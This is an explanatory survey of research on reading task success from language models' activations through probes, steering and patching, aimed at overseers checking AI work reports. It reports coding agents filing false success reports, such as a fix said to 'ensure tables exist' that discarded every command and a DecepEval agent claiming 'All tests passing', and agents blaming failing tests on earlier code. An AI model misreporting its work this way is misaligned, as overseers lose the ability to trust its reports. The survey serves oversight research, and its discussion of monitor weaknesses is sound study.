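# Internal success detectors: what AI models represent about whether a task has succeeded, and how far overseers can rely on it

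## What is an internal success detector, and how is one found?

An internal success detector is a method for telling, from the numbers inside a neural network, whether a task will succeed, is going well or has succeeded. Researchers have built such detectors for language models that answer questions and write code, for models that watch video, and for networks that control robots. Much of the interest comes from the need for oversight, because people now give AI systems jobs that take hours, and the system's closing statement is often their main account of how the job went.

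That account can be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose server kept failing because database tables were missing. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, added code to create the tables and wrote that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its new routine only after the developer complained, and found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. Its statement that the edit solved the problem was a false success report, which is a claim that a task is done when it is not.

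Such claims are common. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine frontier models chains of programming requests, each with a budget of several hours, and graded every step with tests, most of them hidden from the agent. In 52% of the failed steps the agent reported completion and named no failing check. When an agent did hand in a clean report of this kind, the step still failed 57% of the time, against 65% for all steps. So a clean report should lower an overseer's estimate of failure by about eight points. (It depends on the model. For Claude Opus 5.5 the failure rate after a clean report was 26%, and for Grok 4.7 it was 82%.)

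An overseer reading the database report would want to know whether the network represented the bug when it wrote the report and left it out, or whether nothing in the network reflected the bug. Sometimes the text alone is enough to tell. In a trace from *DecepEval* (2026), a test designed to induce deception, a coding agent printed that its implementation was not complete and in the next step filed a report reading "All tests passing". The published account of the database agent includes no such admission, so the overseer has to look at the activations.

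### Judges outside, signals inside

A success detector, in the broad sense, is anything that takes evidence about a run (one attempt at one task) and outputs whether the task succeeded or the probability that it did. Examples include test suites and external judges, which are separate models that read or watch the run and give a verdict. Yang and colleagues' judge, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. For robots, *TOPReward* (2026) turns the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to its next words into a success score for a filmed attempt.

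An internal success signal is information in a model's own activations from which success or failure can be predicted or recognised. It can be useful because the acting model may have computed something that it never wrote down, whereas a judge model sees only the visible record of the run. Finding such a signal requires access to the model's activations. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) could test the outputs of Jev, a commercial model that picks an agent's next action, but could not examine its activations because its weights are closed. The distinction between internal signals and judges is not entirely sharp, since a judge model also has activations in which one can look for a success signal.

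Success detection and the study of networks' internal representations have separate histories. "Success detector" was a working term in robot learning by 2021, when Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *MT-Opt*, trained a network to estimate from the last camera image of an attempt the probability that each task had succeeded, and used its judgment as a reward of 0 or 1. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, later had a vision-language model answer whether a task had succeeded. Both systems judged attempts from the outside. Work on reading networks' internal representations goes back to at least 2015, according to Belinkov (2021), *Probing Classifiers*, and the name "probes" comes from Alain and Bengio, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. Early work on whether language models know what they know includes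 Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who showed that models could predict their own correctness when prompted to assess it, according to the summary by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. That study used much weaker models than today's, but newer experiments investigate the question it raised by examining activations directly.

### Four things "represents success" can mean

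Papers in this area use words like "correctness", "confidence" and "value" loosely to refer to four different targets. Evidence for one target is often poor evidence for another.

One kind of detector predicts, before the model starts answering, whether it will solve the problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues make this prediction from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The prediction cannot distinguish between two attempts at the same question, because both start from the same activations.

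Another is the value of a run in progress. Let r be the reward at the end of the run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let s be the state of the run at some moment. Then

V(s) = E[r | s],

the average final reward over all the ways the run might continue from s. Because r is only ever 0 or 1, the average works out as 1 × P(r = 1 | s) + 0 × P(r = 0 | s), which is just P(r = 1 | s), the probability of success. The average includes the model's own later choices, so the same half-finished program has a higher value in the hands of a stronger model. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, look for a signal of this sort in Qwen3-8B, a small open language model.

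A third possibility is recognition that an outcome has occurred. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran the test suite on every version of a program that a coding agent produced and tested whether the agent's activations at that point encoded the result. The database case shows how this differs from value. The program was broken just after the edit, so a detector of the current outcome should have indicated failure. But the run may still have had a decent value, since the agent could have restarted the server, seen the errors and repaired the routine before reporting.

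Finally, a model can recognize that its last step took effect. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give the example of a phone agent trying to turn on Wi-Fi. The agent's log records that it tapped the switch and completed the task, but the screen shows the switch still off. Whether the tap worked is a narrower question than whether the task will succeed, because a tap can work in a run that will still fail, and the agent can easily repeat a tap that missed.

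### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer takes this list, known as the residual stream, as input and adds an update to it. In both models that Silva and colleagues studied, the list, written h, has 2,048 entries. Anyone reading h has to choose a layer and a token position. The choice matters because, in their experiments, the signal was weakest at the first layer and mostly peaked in the middle of the network.

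The standard instrument is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from h. A logistic probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so z = 0 gives p = 0.5 and z = 1.1 gives p = 0.75. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from runs whose outcomes they know, then adjust w and b, but not the network under study, until p is high for successes and low for failures.

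A probe that works on new tasks shows that the information is present in h in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Probe results can still mislead. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, so Silva and colleagues retrained theirs on shuffled labels and confirmed that performance fell to chance. The information may also be obvious from the input. In two of the three settings that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested, a text household game and a simulated web shop, a classifier given only the text did as well as the probe, because a failed action leaves a phrase such as "Nothing happens." The third setting, phone screens, is stronger evidence because only the text classifier did poorly there. A linear probe's failure proves little, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

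A difference-in-means direction needs no fitted weights. One averages h over examples of success, averages it over examples of failure, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | success) − mean(h | failure).

Each new activation then gets a score for how far it points along v. Jiang and colleagues built their direction from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". In the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the rule-satisfying word from the average after it. The method is simple, and the resulting direction can also be used in experiments on behaviour. But v picks up everything that differs between the two groups. Here the "after" words always come later in the paragraph than the "before" words, so v may partly reflect position in the text. Jiang and colleagues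 warn that their direction may contain components specific to how they built it.

Unlike both of those methods, a sparse autoencoder does not need labels for success from the outset. It is a second network that rewrites h as a longer list z in which almost all entries are zero, and then rebuilds h as b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction belonging to one entry. Training penalises rebuilding errors and the number or size of active entries. Researchers call the entries features and hope that each stands for one recognisable thing. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the features of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, for those that differed most between Python problems it solved and problems it failed. Their best error feature responded to null markers such as "None", but also to stray foreign-language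 tokens. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat any name for a feature as a hypothesis that needs testing on hard counterexamples. They add that information may be present even when the feature for it is inactive, because a more specialised feature may have absorbed it.

### Scoring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a random failure a higher failure score than a random success. Suppose a detector scores two failed runs at 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pair a failure with a success. The failed run has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random guessing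 gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector that outputs the probability of success can be graded the same way after subtracting each score from 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten would leave it unchanged, so an overseer cannot use it to decide where to set an alarm or to tell whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of failure. Its advantage is that setting off the alarm more often does not raise it. Tahimic and Cheng's error feature caught 98.5% of failures, and 70.3% of its alarms were right. An alarm that almost always goes off can produce percentages like these, and the feature's AUROC was only about 0.6.

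| Target | What the detector had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before starting | Maths problems that GPT-OSS-20B would get right or wrong by majority vote of five answers (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.78 at low reasoning effort, 0.64 at high |
| Value of a run in progress | Words before and after the hidden rule was met, for new rules (Jiang and colleagues) | above 0.95 |
| An outcome has occurred | Program versions that pass or fail their tests (Silva and colleagues) | up to 0.83 |
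| The last step took effect | Phone actions that worked or failed, where the log always claims success (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 0.74 to 0.79 |

The figures in these rows are not directly comparable. The highest comes from the same game that was used to find the direction, and it concerns whether a rule has just been met, which is different from whether a long task will end well. The figures also depend on which runs are compared, so Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, separate pooled AUROC, which covers runs of many tasks, from within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model.

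### Changing activations

Researchers can use probes, directions and features to read information from a network without changing its computation. To find out whether the network uses that information, they have to intervene in the computation.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, so h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. When Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards low value on competition maths problems, it backtracked in its reasoning more often, and steering towards high value had the opposite effect. Tahimic and Cheng steered towards correct code and fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the right ones. Such results show that later computation responds to the direction, but not that the model relies on it when left alone, because a strong enough push creates activations that would never arise naturally. When Tahimic and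 Cheng steered towards incorrect code, they settled on a strength about ten times as high, and the model filled its answers with repeated 8s. Steering with an unrelated control feature at that strength did comparable damage.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the network with activations it produced in another. Researchers prepare two inputs that differ in a single respect, such as the same goal and log with the Wi-Fi switch on in one and off in the other. They then copy the activations at a given layer and position from the first run into the second and check whether the decision changes. With this method, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that information from the screen reaches, by the middle layers, the position where the model decides, and that the log's influence takes over in the last layers.

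Patching is the most precise of these tools, but it can make a model appear to use a direction that it doesn't. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount an example by Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which the patched direction combined a part that tracked the concept without affecting the output and a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. The patch carried a signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer by a route that the unpatched model never used. Patching can also miss a route that a network does use, because blocking it may change nothing if a second route leads to the same decision.

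### Decodable, used, reported

Information about whether a task has succeeded is decodable if a probe can extract it from the model's activations. The model uses this information if it affects the model's behavior, and reports it if the model's output states it. Each of these three claims needs separate evidence.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues show the gap between the first two most clearly. On phone screens where the log recorded a success, their probes distinguished working steps from failed ones with the AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 shown above, while the same models' output scores reached only 0.51 to 0.61. Despite the internal evidence of failure, the models continued as if a failed step had worked in 53% to 100% of cases across all three settings when the log described that step as a success.

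Inspecting a probe also doesn't reliably show which features the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. It compared the sparse-autoencoder features that the probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's answer, and the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. The experiment used factual statements and instructed the model to deceive, so the percentages may not carry over to success signals, but there is no obvious reason a success probe would avoid the problem.

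Reporting is a separate question, because a model can mention evidence of failure and still dismiss it. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, 367 stages of work ended with failing tests visible to the agent. In 321 of them, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its changes or had existed before them.

A probe like the one Silva and colleagues trained would have given the developer with the missing tables a probability that the program worked. A low probability would have been a good reason to restart the server before accepting the fix. It would not have shown that the information the probe read affected the agent's choice of the word "ensures", let alone that the agent intended to mislead.

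## Can a language model's success be read from its activations?

Probes can often read a language model's success from its activations with moderate accuracy. On mathematics problems and factual questions, they usually reach an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.9 and beat the model's stated confidence. They beat classifiers that see only the text by much less, and in some tests not at all. The comparison with text matters because an overseer can read the text of any model, including one with closed weights.

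Researchers have read models' activations before a model answers, while it reasons, and after each step of an agent's run. Later readings can draw on more of the model's work, but by then an outside reader also has more text to use.

### Before the answer

Lugoloobi and colleagues predict success from activations at the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and several Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the main test on mathematics, a model succeeded if the majority vote of its five answers was correct. They used validation questions to choose the probe's layer and token position, then scored the probe once on held-out questions.

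On the MATH competition problems, probes for GPT-OSS-20B and the two Qwen2.5-Math models scored 0.84 to 0.86, while a classifier given only the question's word frequencies scored 0.76 to 0.78. So a good deal about whether the model will fail can be predicted from the problem's wording, and the activations add some information. Programming problems showed a similar pattern, with 0.91 for the Qwen2.5-Coder-3B probe and 0.86 for the word-frequency classifier. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a wider gap for code, 0.881 against 0.657, but its baseline used only the length of the prompt.

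A probe might be picking up how hard a question is for anyone, not just for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, whose difficulty had been estimated from students' results. They trained some probes to predict difficulty for students and others to predict the model's own success rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is right and 0 if it is unrelated, was 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, the correlation for its own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, while the correlation for student difficulty hardly changed. The model also wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

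Difficulty for the model is therefore distinct from difficulty for students, and it is harder to read from the activations. The size of the gap is less certain, because GPT-OSS-20B's success rate is based on only five answers. It can therefore take only six values, and at high effort most problems have rates near the top. This kind of noise lowers a correlation whatever the activations contain. Even so, the probes predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did at every level of effort.

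Longer reasoning seems to weaken the forecast as well. Averaged over three mathematics test sets, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while a small nonlinear network reached 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the signal is still present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, but the results for the individual test sets cast doubt on that inference.

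| Test set | Linear, low effort | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Nonlinear, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K, school word problems (1,319) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AIME 2025, a harder competition (30) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

At high effort the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems, and the nonlinear probe's whole advantage comes from how it ranked those two. It did worse than the linear probe on both of the larger sets. The linear probe probably does weaken somewhat, since its score also fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 AMC problems, but its score did not fall on MATH.

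In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to state their confidence from 0 to 100%, which Lugoloobi and colleagues did not do. They compared this stated confidence with a difference-in-means direction built from trivia questions, and with a text classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. On trivia, the direction did best for Llama 3.3 70B, scoring 0.83 against 0.76 for the text classifier and 0.58 for stated confidence, but the text classifier did best for the other five models. On three new kinds of factual question, such as which country a city is in, the direction beat both alternatives in 17 of 18 comparisons across the six models.

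The direction did not carry over to the math problems in GSM8K, where it scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself scored 0.63 to 0.77. Success at recalling a fact and success at solving a problem therefore seem to need different probes. Stated confidence can also be a better signal than the direction. On simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.91 and the direction scored 0.84.

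*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. A second model read the same question, and a probe was trained on its activations to predict whether the first model would succeed. With models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this worked about as well as probing the first model itself. One reason is that the models' outcomes matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Where the outcomes differed, probing the first model itself was slightly better for facts, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on two of the trivia sets, and no better for mathematics. This suggests that a forecast made before a mathematics answer depends mostly on the question, which any capable model can assess.

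Even so, such a forecast can save money, because choosing a model for a question only requires knowing which models are likely to solve it. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that sends each question to the model i with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probe's probability that model i succeeds, cᵢ is the model's usual cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. With λ = 0.4, a cheap model with p = 0.80 and c = 0.1 gets 0.76 and beats an expensive one with p = 0.95 and c = 1, which gets 0.55.

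The router chose among two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. On MATH it reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, while using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for everything gave 92.0% for $40.00. Lugoloobi and colleagues emphasise this saving of about 70%. But medium effort alone, a sensible fixed choice, gave 91.4% for $11.78, so the router added only 0.7 points of accuracy for about 7% more money. The router was most accurate when it ignored cost, reaching 93.1% for $26.18, which was more accurate than any single model and still cheaper than high effort. On GSM8K it matched the best single model's 94.5% at a slightly higher cost. A router with perfect forecasts would have reached 95.7% on MATH for $6.44, so better probes could still help a lot.

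### During reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these intermediate answers to read success before the model had finished. They split each reasoning text into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a change of approach. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the true answer. The researchers merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. A probe then read the last layer's activations at the end of each chunk and estimated the probability that the chunk's answer was right.

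They trained separate probes for six open reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The probe could be a small nonlinear network, but tuning often selected a linear one. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

AUROC is a safer guide than accuracy here, because accuracy makes the probes look better than they are. On MATH, this probe correctly judged about 80% of the intermediate answers, but about 77% of the answers in its training data were correct, so always guessing "correct" would score nearly as well. The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K was 83% accurate while classifying almost every answer as correct.

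The probes' probabilities were more impressive. A detector is well calibrated if, among the answers it scores at 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If 100 answers all get 0.9 and 80 turn out right, the error is 0.1. On MATH the error was 0.03 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and it was at most 0.10 in most of the other combinations of model and benchmark.

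The probes' calibration transferred to new datasets less well than their ranking did. A probe trained on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH answers scored 0.83 on GSM8K, with a calibration error of 0.04. On AIME it still ranked answers fairly well, at 0.76, but its calibration error rose to 0.28. A probe trained on GSM8K scored just 0.56 on the logic puzzles. An overseer who moves a probe to harder problems might still get a useful ranking, but the probabilities may no longer be accurate.

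Zhang and colleagues used the probe's probabilities to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first intermediate answer that cleared a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 cut the number of tokens by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar token count. The experiment shows that the model often continues after reaching an answer that a probe can identify as correct. It doesn't show that detecting this requires activations, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a stopping rule based on the text.

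They also found that correctness was partly predictable before a chunk reached its answer. Such results need careful interpretation, because a model often states its conclusion well before its final answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) checked for this problem in their own earlier experiments, where a probe read the text up to the line marked as the final answer. In 56% of the usable answers to one set of logic questions, that text already contained the correct conclusion. The probe could therefore have been detecting whether a stated answer was correct rather than predicting whether a future one would be.

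Kirin then applied the probe to only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The model was a 2.6-billion-parameter network that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe scored 0.758, while the probabilities that the model gave to its own words scored 0.515, close to chance. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the text itself contains much of the early signal.

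*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result at the end of reasoning. The researchers compared a probe with a text classifier that used eleven simple features, such as how often the model backtracked and where the final answer appeared. On hard mathematics, the classifier scored 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, while the probe scored 0.81 for both. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved prediction, so the activations contained information that those features missed.

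They also examined which failures the probe caught, sampling many continuations from points along each failed attempt to tell whether the model could still have recovered. If an overseer accepted every Qwen3-8B answer that the probe scored at 0.5 or higher, it would accept 47% of the failures in which recovery had remained possible throughout, and 81% of those in which a step partway through had ruled it out. A respectable AUROC can hide this weakness, which is serious in a monitor because attempts past recovery are among those that most need stopping.

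Comparisons with stated confidence favour the probe more strongly. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed the activations of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, after they finished reasoning and before they began to answer. Across four sets of factual questions, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. On one set, where Qwen3-14B answered 27% of questions correctly, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.81, while the probe had an error of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.91. The probe mostly separated questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't, and was much weaker at choosing between answers to the same question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller advantage over stated confidence, of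 0.09 to 0.15 in AUROC, on factual recall and logical reasoning.

Xi and colleagues then replaced the stated confidence in the model's own reasoning texts with the probe's scores, and fine-tuned a base version of the model on the edited texts. On new benchmarks, the calibration error of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. So training can move at least part of the signal into the text, where an overseer without access to the weights can use it.

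A probe that predicts correctness better than a model's stated confidence may still track the model's opinion of its answer more closely than the truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by asking models whether they believed answers, then selecting right answers they rejected and wrong answers they endorsed. A direction in the activations that tracks correctness should score the rejected right answers higher. Lu built directions from right and wrong answers in mathematics and tested them on film questions, and vice versa, in four models of up to 14 billion parameters. In all eight tests, the direction scored the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu selected these conflicts deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common they are. It suggests that a probe may work largely because models are usually right about their own answers,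 and that it may fail when a model is confidently wrong.

### Across an agent's steps

An agent's run is harder to label than an answer because a failed run may contain many good steps. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, describe an agent that had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It went to the right place and searched the shelves, but then hallucinated a drawer and failed. Labelling every step of that run a failure would train a probe to classify the good steps as failures too.

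They therefore estimated a reward for each step by letting the agent continue from that point many times and averaging the final rewards. This is an estimate of the run's value, the same quantity that Jiang and colleagues looked for in Qwen3-8B. To turn it into a label, they compared it with rewards from a calibration set of successful and failing steps, using a method called conformal prediction. For a step with reward r, they computed

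p_s = (successful steps with reward ≤ r, plus 1) / (all successful steps, plus 1)

p_f = (failing steps with reward ≥ r, plus 1) / (all failing steps, plus 1).

A small p means the reward is unusual for that group. The step counts as a success if p_s is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and as a failure if the reverse holds. Suppose the calibration set has 19 steps of each kind and a new step has a reward of 0.8. If six successful steps scored 0.8 or less, p_s = 7/20 = 0.35. If no failing step scored 0.8 or more, p_f = 1/20 = 0.05, so the step counts as a success. The method limits each kind of labelling error to 10%, provided new steps resemble the calibration steps. A step whose reward is normal for both groups gets no label, so the steps used for the probes are mainly the clearer cases.

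The agent was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to imitate expert runs in two text-only simulated worlds. It carried out school experiments in ScienceWorld and household jobs in ALFWorld. Kaur and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each step and layer. The probes were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 73% to 100% accurate on unfamiliar ones, except for one result of 50%. In ALFWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%.

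Success and failure look separable in these figures, but the test sets were probably very small. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is what 20 test cases per step would produce. With 20 cases, a measured accuracy of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 51% to 91%. At step 10 of the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, one layer scored 50% and the other three shown scored 100%, which could happen with only two test cases. Accuracy was also highest at step 2, when the agent had barely begun, so the probes may have been detecting the task's difficulty more than the agent's progress.

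Kaur and colleagues did not compare their probes with stated confidence or a text classifier. This omission matters because a text classifier did as well as the probe in the similar household game that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used. Kaur and colleagues also tried steering the agent by adding a success direction once, at step 3. This raised its accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% from sampling several attempts and keeping the best. Their probing method is promising for an overseer who wants to abort failing runs early, but there is little evidence for it so far.

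### Distance from current frontier models

All of these experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most of the models had between 1.5 and 32 billion. Llama 2, the only model in the agent study, dates from 2023 and is several generations behind the models now sold as coding agents. The results on single questions come from newer models, including Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B, but those are also far weaker than the best current models.

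It is hard to say whether the signal would be stronger or weaker in frontier models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the most consistent signal in their largest model, and Zhang and colleagues generally got better probes from larger models. But Lugoloobi and colleagues found that forecasts got worse as the same model reasoned for longer, and frontier models reason at great length. The signal also becomes harder to measure as models improve and fail less often. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort already had only two failures on AIME 2025, so a useful test on a frontier model would need much harder tasks, and only developers with access to the model's activations could run it.

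## Do language models use their own estimate of success?

Only experiments that change a model's activations can show whether it uses a success signal, and researchers have now run these for several signals. When they push a model towards high confidence, it usually expresses less doubt, gives less explanation and declines fewer questions. But most of these signals track the model's confidence more closely than the truth. Most of the experiments also rely on steering, which is weak evidence of what a model does without intervention.

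### The hidden-rule game

Jiang and colleagues built their value axis from conversations in which it is clear, almost to the word, when things start to go well. Each conversation is a game in which a player rewrites three to eight Wikipedia paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, which is one of 50 and stays the same throughout. Some rules concern form, such as including a semicolon, and others concern content, such as mentioning a type of bird. The player gets up to five tries per paragraph, and receives +1 for satisfying the rule and −1 for missing it. The player works out the rule at a randomly chosen paragraph and satisfies it on the first try from then on.

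In these games, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in the style of Qwen3-8B, with instructions about when to guess wrongly and when to discover the rule. Qwen only processed the transcripts. This let the researchers control the moment of discovery, but it also means that the axis describes how Qwen represents text in which an assistant succeeds. Other tests are needed to show that the same axis matters for Qwen's own work.

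Suppose the rule is to include a dash. Once the player has learned this, it rewrites "I just ate a sandwich" as "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The sentence meets the rule as soon as the player writes the dash. The axis is the mean over the words after the dash minus the mean over the words before it, averaged over the conversations.

Jiang and colleagues score a new passage by averaging the cosine similarity between its activations and v. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

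The axis at layers 21 and 22 separated "after" tokens from "before" tokens with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules that were not used to build it, though position in the paragraph could explain part of that here too. The results on other tasks are more informative. When Qwen had solved a problem from AIME, the mathematics competition, and had to say whether its answer was correct, "yes" scored higher on the axis than "no". Asking whether the answer was *incorrect* reversed the pattern, so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. The score also dropped just before phrases such as "Wait".

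Across 225 programming problems, correct solutions tended to score higher on the axis than corrupted copies. The gap was largest when the corruption shuffled the lines, and next largest when it replaced the variable names with single letters, which doesn't change how the program runs. The gap was smaller for real bugs and syntax errors. So the axis seems to respond more to whether code looks strange than to whether it is wrong.

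To test for causal effects, Jiang and colleagues added the axis to Qwen's activations at layer 21 for every token. They then asked Qwen whether each of 400 partial solutions would reach the right answer. Pushing the activations towards high value raised the share of "yes" answers, and pushing them towards low value lowered it. The effect again reversed when they inverted the question. Pushing towards high value also suppressed backtracking, and in programming it produced shorter solutions with fewer comments and fewer type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. Pushing towards low value produced long solutions with rambling comments.

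In their printed example, steering changed the comments and type hints in Qwen's code but not whether the code was correct. The task was to decide whether one string can be turned into another by repeatedly sorting parts of it. Steered towards low value, Qwen wrote a long comment defending its method. Without steering it wrote no comments, and steered towards high value it dropped the type hints as well. All three programs wrongly report that "ba" cannot be turned into "ab", which takes a single sort.

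### A word that makes the model more confident

Jiang and colleagues also changed the axis's readings through training, using an objective that did not refer to value. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the better-rated one more likely relative to the other. They trained each of 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. After training, the copies picked their word in 88% of trials, up from 27%. That word scored highest on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, which is roughly chance.

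The 15-point increase is real but modest. The copies picked their word far more often than it ranked first on the axis, so in at least half of the trials they chose a word that ranked lower. The axis therefore can't be the main thing determining the choice. A steering test supports this, because raising the value of an option in the user's list did not make the model pick it more often.

Using the word did affect the code the copies wrote, though. The researchers gave 20 of the copies programming problems and asked them to use their preferred word in function and variable names. The solutions had fewer lines, comments and type hints, while a control word made little difference. Copies trained to *avoid* a word did the opposite and explained more when they had to use it.

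The best reason to call the signal confidence rather than truth is that naming a function after a vase made the model write as though less explanation were needed, even though the name does not make the function more likely to work. In one printed example, about ants walking off a plank, the program with the preferred word "vase" swaps the left-moving and right-moving ants and returns the wrong time. The control program, with "candle", is correct and has a comment explaining why. This pair shows that the model can leave out an explanation without having found a better answer, but one pair cannot show that preferred words reduce accuracy in general.

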